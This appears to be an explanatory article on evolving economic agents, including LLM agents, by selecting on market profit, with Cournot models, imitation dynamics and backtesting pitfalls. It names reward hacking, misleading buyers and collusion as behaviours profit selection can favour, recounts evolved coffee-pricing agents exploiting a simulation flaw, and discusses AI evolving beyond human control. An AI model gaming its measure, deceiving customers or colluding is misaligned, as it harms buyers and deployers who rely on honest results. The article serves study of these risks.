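# Evolving Economic Agents on Market Profit: Adaptation, Reward Hacking and Collusion

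## How agents evolve on market profit

Evolving economic agents on market profit means adapting them by selection instead of by design. An economic agent here is a program that trades, sets prices, bids for contracts or serves paying customers on behalf of a deployer, the person or firm that puts it on the market and receives its profit. Many versions of the agent run side by side. Those that earn the most stay in the market, joined by slightly changed copies of themselves, and the next round begins. Economists have used such procedures since the 1990s to model how firms learn to compete, usually with very simple agents. More recently, researchers have applied them to agents built on large language models, where the only change may be to a paragraph of instructions.

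A *variant* is one version of an agent's strategy, in any form that a computer can copy and alter. *Fitness* is the quantity that determines which variants are copied. Here it is some measure of the profit a variant actually made.

### The loop

Selection needs variants that differ, copies that resemble their parents, and some reason why certain variants leave more copies than others. A market can supply the reason. In outline:

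```
create N variants of a starting strategy
repeat for T rounds:
    let all variants trade in the market
    for each variant: fitness = realised profit
    remove the variants that did worst
    for each empty place:
        choose a parent, favouring high fitness
        copy the parent
        alter the copy
```

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran this loop with twenty language-model agents that answered arithmetic questions for pay. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer it submitted. In one market, agents were fined 500 for a wrong answer. In another, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token (a short piece of text, often a word or less) they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was replaced. The program picked a parent at random from the five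 survivors with the highest profit per round, had a language model rewrite a copy of the parent's instructions, and gave the new agent 1,000 units. A run lasted 25 rounds. The agents had no memory, received no feedback and never learned how the market paid, so individual agents could not improve and only the make-up of the population changed.

The population of agents can change quickly. In the market that charged for tokens, about two agents went bankrupt per round, and in eight of the ten runs, all twenty agents left at the end were descended from a single founder.

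A population can also change without any selection, because the altering step tends to push variants in one direction, an effect called *mutation bias*. To measure it, Pilgrim and colleagues ran a neutral version with no payments, in which chance alone decided which agents left and which became parents. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%. With ten runs, that rise is not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after correction for multiple tests), but they do not rule out mutation bias. Without the neutral runs, an experimenter could easily have credited all of such a rise to the market.

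### Three carriers of a strategy

The oldest way to encode an agent's decision in this literature is as a string of bits, which a genetic algorithm evolves. For example, eight bits can encode how much a firm produces, from 0 to 120 units. The string 01010101 is binary for 85, and the largest value, 11111111, is 255, so 01010101 stands for 85/255 of 120 units, or 40.

*Selection* commonly draws parents with probability proportional to their profit, so a string that earned twice as much is twice as likely to be drawn. *Crossover* cuts two parents at the same random point and swaps the tails. Cutting 01010101 (40 units) and 10000000 (about 60) after the third bit produces the children 01000000 and 10010101, roughly 30 and 70 units, both outside the range of their parents. *Mutation* then flips individual bits with some small probability. Flipping the last bit of 01010101 changes output from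 40 to 39.5 units, while flipping the first raises it to 100.

The mutation rate needs to be chosen carefully. In *Coevolutionary Genetic Algorithms for Establishing Nash Equilibrium in Symmetric Cournot Games*, Protopapas, Battaglia and Kosmatopoulos (2018) tried rates from one bit in ten down to one in 100,000. High rates kept breaking up good strings the population had found, and at very low rates the runs ended before it found good ones.

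A strategy can also be a pricing rule with an adjustable parameter. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Cliff, 2021) describes a trader whose whole strategy is one number, s, between −1 and +1. The trader draws its price quotes at random, and at s = 0 every permitted price is equally likely. Towards one end of the range, quotes cluster near the trader's limit, the worst price it may accept, so it trades quickly at thin margins. Towards the other end, quotes stay away from the limit and the trader waits for better terms. To adapt, a single trader holds a population of s values, trades with each for a set time and ranks them by profit per second. It keeps the best value and replaces the rest with copies of it, each shifted by a small random amount.

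Phelps, McBurney and colleagues, in *Co-evolutionary auction mechanism design*, went further and used genetic programming to evolve the form of the rule. The variants were small programs made of arithmetic, comparisons and market quotes, and crossover swapped branches between programs.

When the agents are language models, the inherited traits can be carried in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any task, while the underlying model stays the same. In the arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues, the founding prompt only described an answering service and told the agent how to submit a number. A separate call to the same model mutated the prompts, following an instruction that began "Rewrite the following system prompt with variation" and mentioned no goal. The variants are in plain English, so anyone can read them. Late prompts from the market that fined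 errors include "Double-check your calculations", and those from the market that charged for tokens include "You are a silent calculator".

Past results can also guide mutation. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads transcripts of earlier attempts along with their scores and any written feedback, diagnoses what went wrong and rewrites the prompt to fix it. The rewrite joins the pool only if it beats its parent on a small batch of tasks. The method chooses the next parent from prompts that do best on at least one task, not only the overall leader, so that the search does not get stuck on an early favourite. If the score were profit, the model could use the results to write prompts aimed at profitable behaviour, which blind mutation can find only by chance.

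### How selection differs from reinforcement learning

Gradient-based reinforcement learning, the standard way of training a model on rewards, also makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, but it does so by calculation inside one model. The model takes an action a, a reward R arrives, and the algorithm works out which small change to the model's parameters θ would have made that action more probable. In its simplest form the update is

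θ_new = θ_old + α · R · ∇ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability the model gave to the action, ∇ stands for the derivatives with respect to the parameters, and α is the step size.

Selection needs only a profit figure for each variant and a way to copy variants, so it works on a bit string, a program, or a closed model that a deployer can prompt but not retrain. It suits profit because it doesn't require derivatives, and one can rarely write profit as an explicit formula and differentiate it, as *Towards Evology* (2022) notes for trading strategies. Selection can also need fewer trial runs than gradient methods. On six tasks, none of them a market, Agrawal and colleagues report that their prompt evolution beat a widely used gradient method by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer runs. Much of that reduction presumably comes from the written feedback their method uses, which a profit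 figure alone would not provide.

The weights of a model can evolve too. An evolution strategy makes N copies of the model, adds random noise ε to the weights of each, scores the copies, and moves the original towards the noise that scored well. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the step as

θ_new = θ_old + α · (1/N) · Σ r̂ₙ εₙ

with r̂ₙ the normalised reward of copy n. The sum approximates a gradient, though nobody has computed one. According to *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), populations of just 30 sufficed for models with billions of weights. The approaches also combine: in *Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026), system prompts mutate and cross over while gradient updates change the weights.

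Choosing the best of several outputs and training on it is also a form of selection. Random sampling supplies the variants, the reward score is their fitness, and training passes the winner's traits on to later outputs. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language model, describes drawing K outputs, picking the one with the highest reward, and using it for a gradient update. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) repeats a similar process in rounds, collecting 2,048 winners, each the best of 32 samples, training on them, and then sampling from the new model. Without training, the gain is not heritable, because plain best-of-N sampling leaves the model unchanged, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes.

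Selection on profit can quickly make a rare behavior common. Suppose a model produces a certain sales pitch 1% of the time, and that pitch earns more than any other. The chance that it appears at least once in 32 samples is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27.5%, and it is the top earner whenever it appears. A model that imitated the top earners perfectly would then use the pitch about 27.5% of the time, and almost always after one more cycle. Real training imitates less perfectly, so the pitch would spread more slowly.

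### A market with two firms

To say what selection on profit leads to, one needs a market where the possible outcomes are known exactly. Economists have long used the Cournot market, in which firms simultaneously choose quantities and the total determines the price. Let there be two firms with outputs q₁ and q₂, and let the margin, the price minus the cost of making one unit, be 120 minus total output. Firm 1 then earns

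π₁ = q₁ · (120 − q₁ − q₂)

and firm 2 likewise. Each extra unit brings in the margin but also lowers the margin on every other unit, including the rival's.

In the *monopoly outcome*, the firms act as one and choose total output Q to maximise their joint profit, Q(120 − Q). The derivative, 120 − 2Q, is zero at Q = 60. Split evenly, this gives each firm 30 units at a margin of 60, for a profit of 1,800.

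If instead each firm maximises its own profit and takes the other's output as given, firm 1 sets the derivative of π₁ with respect to q₁ to zero, which gives 120 − 2q₁ − q₂ = 0, or q₁ = (120 − q₂)/2. Firm 2's condition is the same with the subscripts swapped, and both hold only when each firm produces 40 units. The margin is then 40 and each firm earns 1,600. This is a *Nash outcome*, meaning that neither firm can earn more by changing only its own quantity.

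Finally, the *Walrasian outcome* is the one that perfect competition would produce. Each firm acts as if its own output had no effect on the price, so it keeps expanding as long as the margin is positive. The margin reaches zero at a total output of 120 units, where each firm produces 60 and neither makes a profit.

| Outcome | Output per firm | Margin | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
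| Nash | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Walrasian | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Buyers would rank the rows in the opposite order from the firms, because buyers get the most goods at the lowest price in the Walrasian case.

### Coevolution

In this market a variant has no fixed fitness, because its profit depends on what the other firm produces. Compare a variant that always produces 30 with one that always produces 50:

| Rival's output | Profit of the 30-unit variant | Profit of the 50-unit variant |
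|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2,100 | 2,500 |
| 40 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 60 | 900 | 500 |

The rivals can evolve as well. In a large population of these two variants, firms meet in random pairs, and a share x of them produces 50. A 50-unit firm earns 1,000 against another 50-unit firm and 2,000 against a 30-unit firm, for an average of 2,000 − 1,000x. A 30-unit firm earns 1,200 against a 50-unit firm and 1,800 against another 30-unit firm, for an average of 1,800 − 600x. The 50-unit variant therefore earns more and spreads when x is below one half, and earns less and shrinks when x is above it. The population settles at an even split, where the average output is 40, the Nash quantity, although no firm produces 40 itself.

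This is *coevolution*, meaning that each variant's fitness depends on other variants that are also evolving. An ordinary genetic algorithm optimizes a fixed objective, but Protopapas and colleagues explain that in a coevolutionary one, the objective changes with the players' choices.

When Cliff let a single seller adapt while everyone else kept to a fixed rule, the seller's s rose from zero for about eight and a half simulated days and then hovered around 0.85, close to the most profitable value for that market. When all traders adapted at once, the most profitable value was no longer fixed, and strategies held steady for hundreds of thousands of interactions before shifting. *Towards Evology* describes how even a good trading strategy's returns fall as more wealth follows it, an effect that tuning on past data can miss. *FinEvo* (2026) accordingly models a mix of trading strategies in one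 market, with proportions that change through selection, the arrival of new strategies and random disturbance.

Coevolution can drive improvement. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to evolve small programs that try to crash one another inside a simulated computer. A program evolved in a single round, against one opponent, typically beat only about 28% of a set of human-written programs. When each new program had to beat all its predecessors, the programs became steadily more general. But Phelps and colleagues warn that arms races like this are hard to achieve and that coevolving populations often settle into a mediocre stable state. In *Exploring Coevolutionary Dynamics of Competitive Arms-Races*, Alexandrov, Cliff and Figuero (2021) raise the same worry about financial markets, where automated traders might all become well adapted to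 one another and still earn less than they could.

Buyers may benefit from the firms earning less than they could. The loop selects variants only on profit, which a variant can make by serving customers well, by reward hacking (scoring well on the measure without doing the job it stood for), by misleading buyers, or by colluding with rivals to keep prices high. The questions are which of these behaviours the loop selects and whether anyone wants it.

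## When selection by profit produces competent economic behaviour

Economists have long argued that selection on profit can make firms behave sensibly even when nobody running them can work out the best course of action. The classic statement is Alchian (1950), *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Alchian pointed out that firms can't follow the textbook rule of choosing the action that maximises profit under uncertainty, because each action has a range of possible profits and the ranges overlap. If one action has a higher average profit and another carries less risk, the rule doesn't determine which one a manager should choose.

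Alchian therefore looked at what happens to firms rather than what they intend. Profitable firms survive and unprofitable ones disappear, however they reached their decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving, even though no traveller planned their route. If the petrol stations move to another road, the pattern of traffic changes without any traveller changing route.

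Real managers copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup, and because they copy imperfectly, they sometimes find something better by accident. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. Researchers now run the same loop on language-model agents.

He claimed fairly little for it. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as a runner can win a race in which everybody loafs. Milton Friedman went further in 1953. He argued that selection justifies economists in assuming that firms maximise profit, since firms that behave otherwise run out of resources (as recounted in Blume and Easley, 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). Firms then behave *as if* they had calculated how to maximise profit. Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter later supplied a mechanism. In their model,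 firms follow fixed routines and reinvest what they earn, so those with the most profitable routine grow fastest and come to dominate. Prices are fixed and every firm has the same technology, which guarantees a single best routine.

*Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of evolutionary research on strategy and organisation, reports that Winter asked in 1964 under what conditions selection would reproduce the behaviour of profit-maximising firms. At a minimum, someone has to try a good strategy, copies have to preserve it, profit has to reflect its quality, and it has to stay profitable as the market changes.

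### Variety and inheritance

Selection can only spread behaviour that is already present, so, as Blume and Easley note, it cannot select a profit maximiser if no firm maximises profit. In the two-firm Cournot market described earlier, each firm produces 40 units and earns 1,600 at the Nash outcome. Suppose instead that the only variants produce 50 or 60 units. The 50-unit variant earns more than the 60-unit one against either rival, so it takes over, and every firm ends up earning 1,000. An observer who saw only the survivors might conclude that 50 was the best quantity.

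Mutation can supply the missing variants, but how easily it does so depends on how the program stores a strategy. A study in *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality* (Waltman, 2011) criticises the binary encoding common in evolutionary models of markets. The eight-bit code for outputs from 0 to 120 units illustrates one well-known difficulty. The string 01111111 stands for 59.8 units, and the next larger output, 60.2 units, is 10000000. A firm that would gain from this small increase has to flip all eight bits at once. Flipping only the first bit would raise its output to 120 units.

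Small improvements can also stop short of the best outcome. Alchian compared a firm that learns by trial and error to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but it may have to go down first to reach the top of the mound.

### Luck mistaken for skill

A long record of profit is weaker evidence of ability than it seems. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and, if players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen after a thousand years. The number of pairs left falls only with the square root of time, so after a hundred times as long, roughly a tenth as many remain. A firm may therefore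 have lasted a century by chance, and one cannot judge whether it did without knowing how many firms started.

The same problem arises in the evolutionary loop. Let one variant earn 100 per round on average and another 90, and let chance move each variant's profit up or down with a standard deviation of 100. If the noise is normally distributed and independent from round to round, the worse variant has this chance of coming out ahead:

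| Rounds before the comparison | Chance that the worse variant leads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47% |
| 100 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

An experimenter who selects after every round is then choosing parents almost at random. Ranking variants by average profit doesn't help if some have played only once. When Pilgrim and colleagues fined agents for wrong answers, a newcomer with one lucky answer would average 100 per round and outrank an agent that had answered 19 of 20 questions correctly and averaged 75. Accuracy still rose to 94%, so selection can tolerate a lot of noise when the differences between variants are large. Longer trials would make the ranking more reliable but slow adaptation, and the market may change in the meantime.

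### Whether the fittest trader is the rational one

Even without any confusion of luck and skill, the variant that survives need not be the one that decides best. Suppose traders can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on an event that has a 60% chance of happening. A trader who stakes everything each time maximises expected profit, which is 20% of the stake, but has only a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten bets. For a trader who always stakes a fraction f of current wealth, the long-run growth rate per bet is

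g(f) = 0.6 · ln(1 + f) + 0.4 · ln(1 − f)

The derivative is zero at f = 0.2. Staking this growth-maximising fraction is known as the Kelly rule, and other traders do worse for different reasons:

| Trader | Stake | Expected profit per bet | Growth rate per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the odds, follows the Kelly rule | 20% | 4% | 2.0% |
| Believes the chance is 55%, follows the Kelly rule | 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
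| Knows the odds, strongly dislikes risk | 5% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Knows the odds, likes risk | 50% | 10% | −3.4% |

The second trader's wealth grows faster than the third's, even though the third has accurate beliefs and is only more cautious. Blume and Easley report that this can also happen in asset markets, where the traders' own demand sets the prices. Selection there favours the rule that makes a trader's share of total wealth grow fastest, and some perfectly rational rules lose to irrational ones.

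Firms can fail in a similar way. Blume and Easley describe work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner in which a firm maximises the expected value of the dividends it pays its owners. It does this by paying out any earnings above a certain level, which caps its reserves, so a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it. Firms that keep more money last longer but are worse for their owners.

Friedman's claim holds up better where traders can buy and sell contracts on every possible future event (*complete markets*). *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves that a trader's survival in such an economy depends only on patience and the accuracy of the trader's beliefs, not on attitude to risk. This is because traders with different beliefs make extreme trades. Each is willing to trade away wealth in futures that seem impossible for more in futures that seem likely, so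 the trader with correct beliefs ends up with wealth in the future that happens.

If some of those claims can't be traded, the result may reverse. Traders who are too optimistic about an asset push its price up, and rational traders may respond by spending more now and saving less. This is the best choice for them at those prices, but it shrinks their wealth until they no longer affect the market.

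Anyone who evolves trading agents makes a similar choice when deciding how many bets to run before comparing them. A variant that stakes everything on each bet ranks first 60% of the time after one bet, but has almost certainly gone bankrupt after a thousand.

### When the market moves with the strategies

Firms that must decide on output before they know the price can make the market unstable by reacting sensibly to it. Economists study this in the cobweb model, which suits crops well because a farmer plants months before selling. Suppose each farmer expects last year's price to return. A high price then leads to a large harvest, which pushes the price down, and the low price leads to a small harvest. If supply responds strongly enough, the swings grow. For example, let

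price this year = 110 − 1.2 · (price last year)

At a price of 50 nothing would change. From a price of 55, however, the next four prices are 44, 57.2, 41.4 and 60.4.

In 1994 the economist Jasmina Arifovic replaced this forecasting rule with a genetic algorithm whose strings encoded how much each firm produced. The population settled on the equilibrium price under a wider range of supply and demand conditions than other learning rules economists had studied did, including conditions in which the simple rule above diverges. Her version included a step called election, in which a new string entered the population only if it would have earned more than its parents at the previous period's price. Alchian's travellers made no such check before driving off. Being able to estimate what an untried strategy would have earned gives a firm a little foresight, which partly explains the algorithm's success.

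Nelson and Winter recognised that the most profitable routine could change with market conditions, although they kept prices fixed. *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (Blume and Easley, 2002) lets prices respond. In its model, each firm can spend only what it has retained from past earnings, and profit maximisers drive out equally patient rivals that consistently earn a lower return. This supports Friedman's claim that selection favours profit maximisers, but the market may still not behave as he argued it would, as the textbook predicts. As firms grow, they produce more and the price of their product falls, so a different kind of firm becomes the most profitable. If prices are sensitive enough, the market can cycle for ever or fluctuate without repeating. In one of the paper's examples, the economy produces less than its resources allow.

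Allowing firms to raise money from investors doesn't restore the argument. If every investor has correct expectations, badly run firms never receive capital, so selection has none to eliminate. If some investors have wrong expectations, their wealth may still grow, and they can keep unprofitable firms in business by funding them.

### Chaos with two firms

Learning can make a market erratic even with only two identical firms and one product. *Learning in Markets* (Cheung, Leonardos and Piliouras, 2021) studies Cournot firms that adjust output by gradient ascent. Each firm calculates how a small change in output would affect its profit, then changes output in the direction that raises profit. The model has no competing variants for profit to select among, but many adaptive pricing programs learn in a comparable way.

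Suppose buyers spend a fixed total of 1 on the product, and each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms produce x₁ and x₂, firm 1 earns

π₁ = x₁/(x₁ + x₂) − x₁

At the Nash outcome, each firm produces 0.25 and earns 0.25. When both start from the same output x, their outputs stay equal, and a step of size η takes them to

x_new = x + η · (1/(4x) − 1)

Near the Nash outcome, each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 4η. The firms therefore home in on it if η is below 0.5 and overshoot by more each time if η is larger. At η = 0.8, two markets that start almost identically soon have little in common:

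| Step | Output per firm, starting at 0.300 | Output per firm, starting at 0.301 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.567 | 0.574 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 0.955 |
| 6 | 0.102 | 0.113 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.463 |
| 10 | 0.726 | 1.400 |

Each firm takes in 0.5, so it loses money whenever it produces more than 0.5. Cheung and colleagues prove that such dynamics can be Li–Yorke chaotic, meaning that there are uncountably many pairs of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate again. With n firms, chaos can occur at step sizes as small as the order of 1/n, so a step that is safe for two firms may be too large for twenty. Cheung and colleagues attribute the instability to market power, because every firm tries to move the price at once without allowing for the others doing the same.

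Smaller steps can prevent it. Cheung and colleagues also propose a different rule for markets where each firm is too small to affect the price. Each firm divides its budget among products in proportion to the revenue each product brought in last time, up to the limit of its capital. The market then settles from any starting point at which every firm invests something in every product. If the two firms above followed this rule, each would spend its entire revenue of 0.5 on production and make no profit. Output would be stable at the competitive level, which would benefit buyers but not a deployer who wanted profit.

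### Agents bred to sell coffee

In the 1990s, David Midgley, Robert Marks and Lee Cooper bred pricing agents for Folgers, Maxwell House and Chock Full O'Nuts, three brands of ground coffee that competed in a supermarket chain. *Refining the Breeding of Hybrid Strategies* (Marks, Midgley and Cooper, 1997) summarises and extends the original experiment. A statistical model with more than 180 parameters, fitted to supermarket sales data, estimated how much coffee each brand would sell at given prices and promotions.

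Each agent chose among four combinations of price and promotion based on what all three brands had done the week before, which gives 4³ = 64 possible situations. An agent was a string of 134 bits, with two bits specifying its action in each situation and six describing an imaginary week before the game started. A population of 25 such strings evolved by playing one another, with profit as fitness.

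The experimenters then replaced one human manager at a time in the historical record with an agent. The best agents earned more than the managers of two of the brands and nearly as much as the manager of the market leader. Marks and colleagues admit that the comparison was unfair because the other brands' managers had already made their moves and could not respond to the agent.

The agents also owed some of their success to rules that the experimenters copied from the supermarket chain. Only one brand could price low in any week, and no brand could do so two weeks in a row. Without these rules, all agents got stuck at the lowest price and made little profit.

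When Marks and colleagues gave the agents eight actions instead of four, the agents evolved to exploit a flaw in the simulation. The program limited total sales to what customers could plausibly drink or store, but it needed seven weeks of sales to calculate the limit. The agents cut prices and sold enormous amounts during those seven weeks. The experimenters then stopped counting profits from that period.

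The researchers also tried eight actions invented without looking at what managers did, including prices higher than any in the historical menu. They expected the agents to do worse. But in the most common pattern of play, Folgers earned about $2,009 a week, compared with $881, and Maxwell House earned $2,801, compared with $880. One possible explanation is that managers had learned to compete too hard. But the sales model ignored other supermarkets, where real customers could have gone when prices rose, so the extra profit may have existed only in the simulation.

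A further test compared agents from late in the run with agents from early on. Marks and colleagues took three early agents, replaced one of them with a highly evolved agent for the same brand, and measured how that brand's weekly profit changed:

| Brand | 25 strings per brand, 100 generations | 250 strings, 80 generations | 250 strings, 160 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folgers | −$15 | −$28 | −$87 |
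| Maxwell House | −$20 | −$518 | −$513 |
| Chock Full O'Nuts | +$82 | −$191 | −$24 |

More evolution mostly made the agents worse at playing against beginners. Marks and colleagues first suspected genetic drift, in which useful bits disappear from a small population by chance, but populations ten times as large did no better. One plausible explanation is that the agents had adapted to opponents as evolved as themselves, and selection did not reward them for retaining the ability to play against others. An agent that has only competed with agents from its own population is likely to perform poorly when a different kind of competitor enters the market.

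### Strategies fitted to past prices

Trading strategies are often tested on historical prices, where luck and changes in the market together make the results unreliable. Suppose someone tests 1,000 independent strategies, each with an expected return of zero and a yearly standard deviation of 20%. Over ten years of data, each strategy's average yearly return has a standard deviation of 20/√10, or about 6.3%. The best of the 1,000 will on average lie about 3.2 of these standard deviations above zero, so it will appear to have earned about 20% a year for a decade even though its expected return next year is still zero.

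Evolution makes this worse because it tests many variants and then refines the winners, fitting them more closely to accidents in the data. The usual safeguard is to evolve strategies on one period and judge them on a later one not used for selection. The later period is a fair test only once, because an experimenter who looks at the result, adjusts the loop and tries again has started to select on that period too.

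A language model's training data may include accounts of a market crash, so an agent built on that model that sells just before the crash in a historical test may be using that information. A fair test of such an agent has to use prices from after the model's training data ends.

Recorded prices don't react to the agent's orders, so even a fair test on later prices doesn't measure how returns fall as more money follows a strategy.

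### Breeding or natural selection

Some researchers expect AI systems to start evolving outside anyone's control. In a 2026 exchange in PNAS, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned about evolvable AI, and Boudry replied that human selection of AI resembles domestication. Farmers decide which cows breed, which has made cows tamer, whereas wild animals reproduce whether or not people like how they turn out.

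Market selection falls somewhere between the two. A deployer who reads the evolved prompts and discards the ones that mislead customers acts like a breeder. If a program instead copies whichever prompts earned the most overnight, customers' spending determines which prompts are copied, and nobody has approved the result.

The dispute is therefore partly empirical. Boudry's comparison would gain support if deployers regularly noticed bad traits in profitable agents and eliminated them by no longer copying those agents. The warning would gain support if unwanted traits kept spreading despite attempts to remove them, or if agents began to arrange their own copying. Pilgrim and colleagues offer their arithmetic market as evidence in this debate because accuracy collapsed there, though nobody chose that outcome. But they built the copying loop themselves and could have stopped it at any time,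 so their experiment shows that selection can produce unwanted traits, not that people would be unable to control that process.

A breeder's control does not guarantee a good result either. Dog breeders selected for flat faces, and many of the dogs now have trouble breathing.

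## Own, relative and shared profit as the measure of success

Anyone who selects agents by profit must decide whose profit to count and what to compare it with. In the two-firm Cournot market, that decision alone can move the price from the monopoly level down to cost.

In that market the margin is 120 minus total output, and each firm produces 30 units at the monopoly outcome, 40 at the Nash outcome and 60 at the Walrasian outcome. Suppose both firms start with the same output and firm 1 then tries a different one:

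| Both firms produce | Firm 1 switches to | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 1,800 → 2,000 | 1,800 → 1,500 | 3,600 → 3,500 |
| 40 | 50 | 1,600 → 1,500 | 1,600 → 1,200 | 3,200 → 2,700 |
| 40 | 30 | 1,600 → 1,500 | 1,600 → 2,000 | 3,200 → 3,500 |
| 60 | 50 | 0 → 500 | 0 → 600 | 0 → 1,100 |

A loop that compares firm 1's profit with its previous profit rejects both changes from 40 units. It accepts the increase from 30 and the cut from 60.

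A loop that copies whichever firm earned more in the latest round behaves differently. If firm 1 raises its output from 40 to 50 units, its own profit falls by 100 and firm 2's falls by 400. Firm 1 now earns more, so firm 2 copies it, and both end up producing 50 units and earning 1,000. At the Walrasian outcome, where both firms produce 60 units and earn nothing, a cut to 50 raises firm 1's profit to 500. Firm 2 still produces 60 and earns 600, so the cut doesn't spread, and firm 1 goes back to 60.

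If the loop scores both firms on their joint profit, it accepts the cut from 40 to 30 and keeps adjusting until total output is 60. Joint profit doesn't determine how much each firm produces, because outputs of 50 and 10 also yield 3,600. The firms end up at 30 each if they run the same variant.

One formula covers all these cases. Let firm 1's score be its own profit plus k times its rival's:

S = π₁ + k · π₂

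Setting the derivative with respect to q₁ to zero gives 120 − 2q₁ − (1 + k)q₂ = 0. If both firms use the same score and produce the same quantity q, then

q = 120 / (3 + k)

With k = 0, each firm cares only about its own profit and produces 40. With k = −1, it cares about its lead over the rival and produces 60. With k = 1, it cares about joint profit and produces 30.

### Why copying the leader drives the price down to cost

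Biologists call an act spiteful if it harms both the animal performing it and another animal. W. D. Hamilton showed that such behaviour can spread in a small population if it harms the others more than the animal performing it. *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning* (Vallee and Yildizoglu, 2007) describes how the economist Mark Schaffer applied this idea to firms in 1989. A firm that raises output above the Nash level is spiteful in this sense, because it gives up some profit and its rivals lose more.

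Firm 1's lead over firm 2 is

π₁ − π₂ = (q₁ − q₂)(120 − q₁ − q₂)

The larger firm earns more when the margin is positive and loses more when it is negative. If both firms produce 60 and firm 1 then changes its output by d, its profit minus firm 2's is −d², so it falls behind whether it expands or cuts back.

Copying the more profitable firm can also push output too high. If firm 1 jumps from 40 to 70 units, it earns 700 and firm 2 earns 400. Firm 2 then copies firm 1, and each loses 1,400. If one of them tries 60, it loses 600 while the other loses 700, so the other copies the lower output.

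*The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) proved a general version of this result. In the model, any number of identical firms sell the same product. Each firm copies the quantity that earned the most in the previous round, but occasionally tries a random one instead. As these experiments become rarer, the share of time in which every firm produces the Walrasian quantity approaches 100%.

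The proof shows that firms producing the Walrasian quantity earn more than firms producing any other quantity in the same market. At the Walrasian price, by definition, no quantity earns more than the Walrasian one. If the other firms produce less, total output is lower and the price rises above the Walrasian level, which benefits the Walrasian firms more because they sell more units. If the other firms produce more, the price falls below the Walrasian level, which hurts the other firms more because they are the ones selling more units.

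If one firm happens to try the Walrasian quantity, that quantity can therefore spread to the whole market, but a single firm's move away from it never spreads. The market can leave the Walrasian outcome only if at least two firms experiment at once. If each firm experiments once in a thousand rounds, a given pair does so together about once in a million.

*Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) extended the theorem to other situations where each participant's payoff depends on its own action and the total of everyone's actions, such as the use of a common resource.

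A firm that copies the most profitable firm in its market is hard to exploit. *Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) describes an earlier experiment in which people played a Cournot market against computers programmed with various learning rules. On average, the people easily beat every rule except imitation.

The two-firm market shows why. Firm 1's lead can also be written as q₁(120 − q₁) − q₂(120 − q₂). The value of q(120 − q) is 3,200 at 40 units and 3,600 at 60. If the imitator starts at 40 and the opponent produces 60, the opponent leads by 400 in that round. The imitator then produces 60 as well, and no quantity gives the opponent a further lead. Moving to 50 first and then to 60 gives leads of 300 and 100, which also total 400. Even an opponent who knows what the imitator will do can't win by more than 400, however long they play. Duersch and colleagues prove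 that similar limits hold in many two-player games, though not in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always copies the last winning move can lose every round.

An imitator that nobody can beat may still earn nothing. At 60 units each, neither firm is ahead and neither makes a profit.

Vega-Redondo's theorem also relies on the firms being identical. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) show in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that with the slightest difference in costs, imitators spend some of their time at every common quantity. For example, suppose firm 1's unit cost is lower by 1, both firms produce 60, and firm 1 then cuts to 59. Firm 1 now earns 118 and firm 2 earns 60, so firm 2 copies the cut, although firm 1 earns more only because of its lower cost. Further one-unit cuts by firm 1 would spread the same way until both firms produced 40.

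Yet when Apesteguia and colleagues tested for this fragility in experiments, the Walrasian outcome still predicted behaviour well. The tendency to copy large producers seems stronger in practice than the theorem's assumptions suggest.

### Learning from rivals or from one's own past

An evolutionary loop can run across firms or inside each one. *An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) compared the two using genetic algorithms in a Cournot market. In the social version, each firm had a single string, and the algorithm copied strings from profitable firms to others. Output rose to the Walrasian level. In the individual version, each firm had its own population of strings, used one per round, recorded the profit, and after a number of rounds bred new strings from its most profitable ones. Total output settled at the Nash level.

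Firms in both versions selected on realised profit. In the individual version, however, a firm compared only its own results from different rounds, so harming a rival brought no advantage. If its rival produced 40 units, a firm would earn 1,600 with its 40-unit string and 1,500 with its 50-unit string, so it would keep the 40-unit string. The 50-unit string would also reduce the rival's profit to 1,200, but the firm's comparison would not include that loss.

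Other researchers have disputed how general this result is. In *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model* (2006), Arifovic and Maschek return to the question because Arifovic's 1994 algorithms had reached the Walrasian outcome with both kinds of learning. Vallee and Yildizoglu report that the criticism concerned the details of Vriend's algorithm and the firms' costs.

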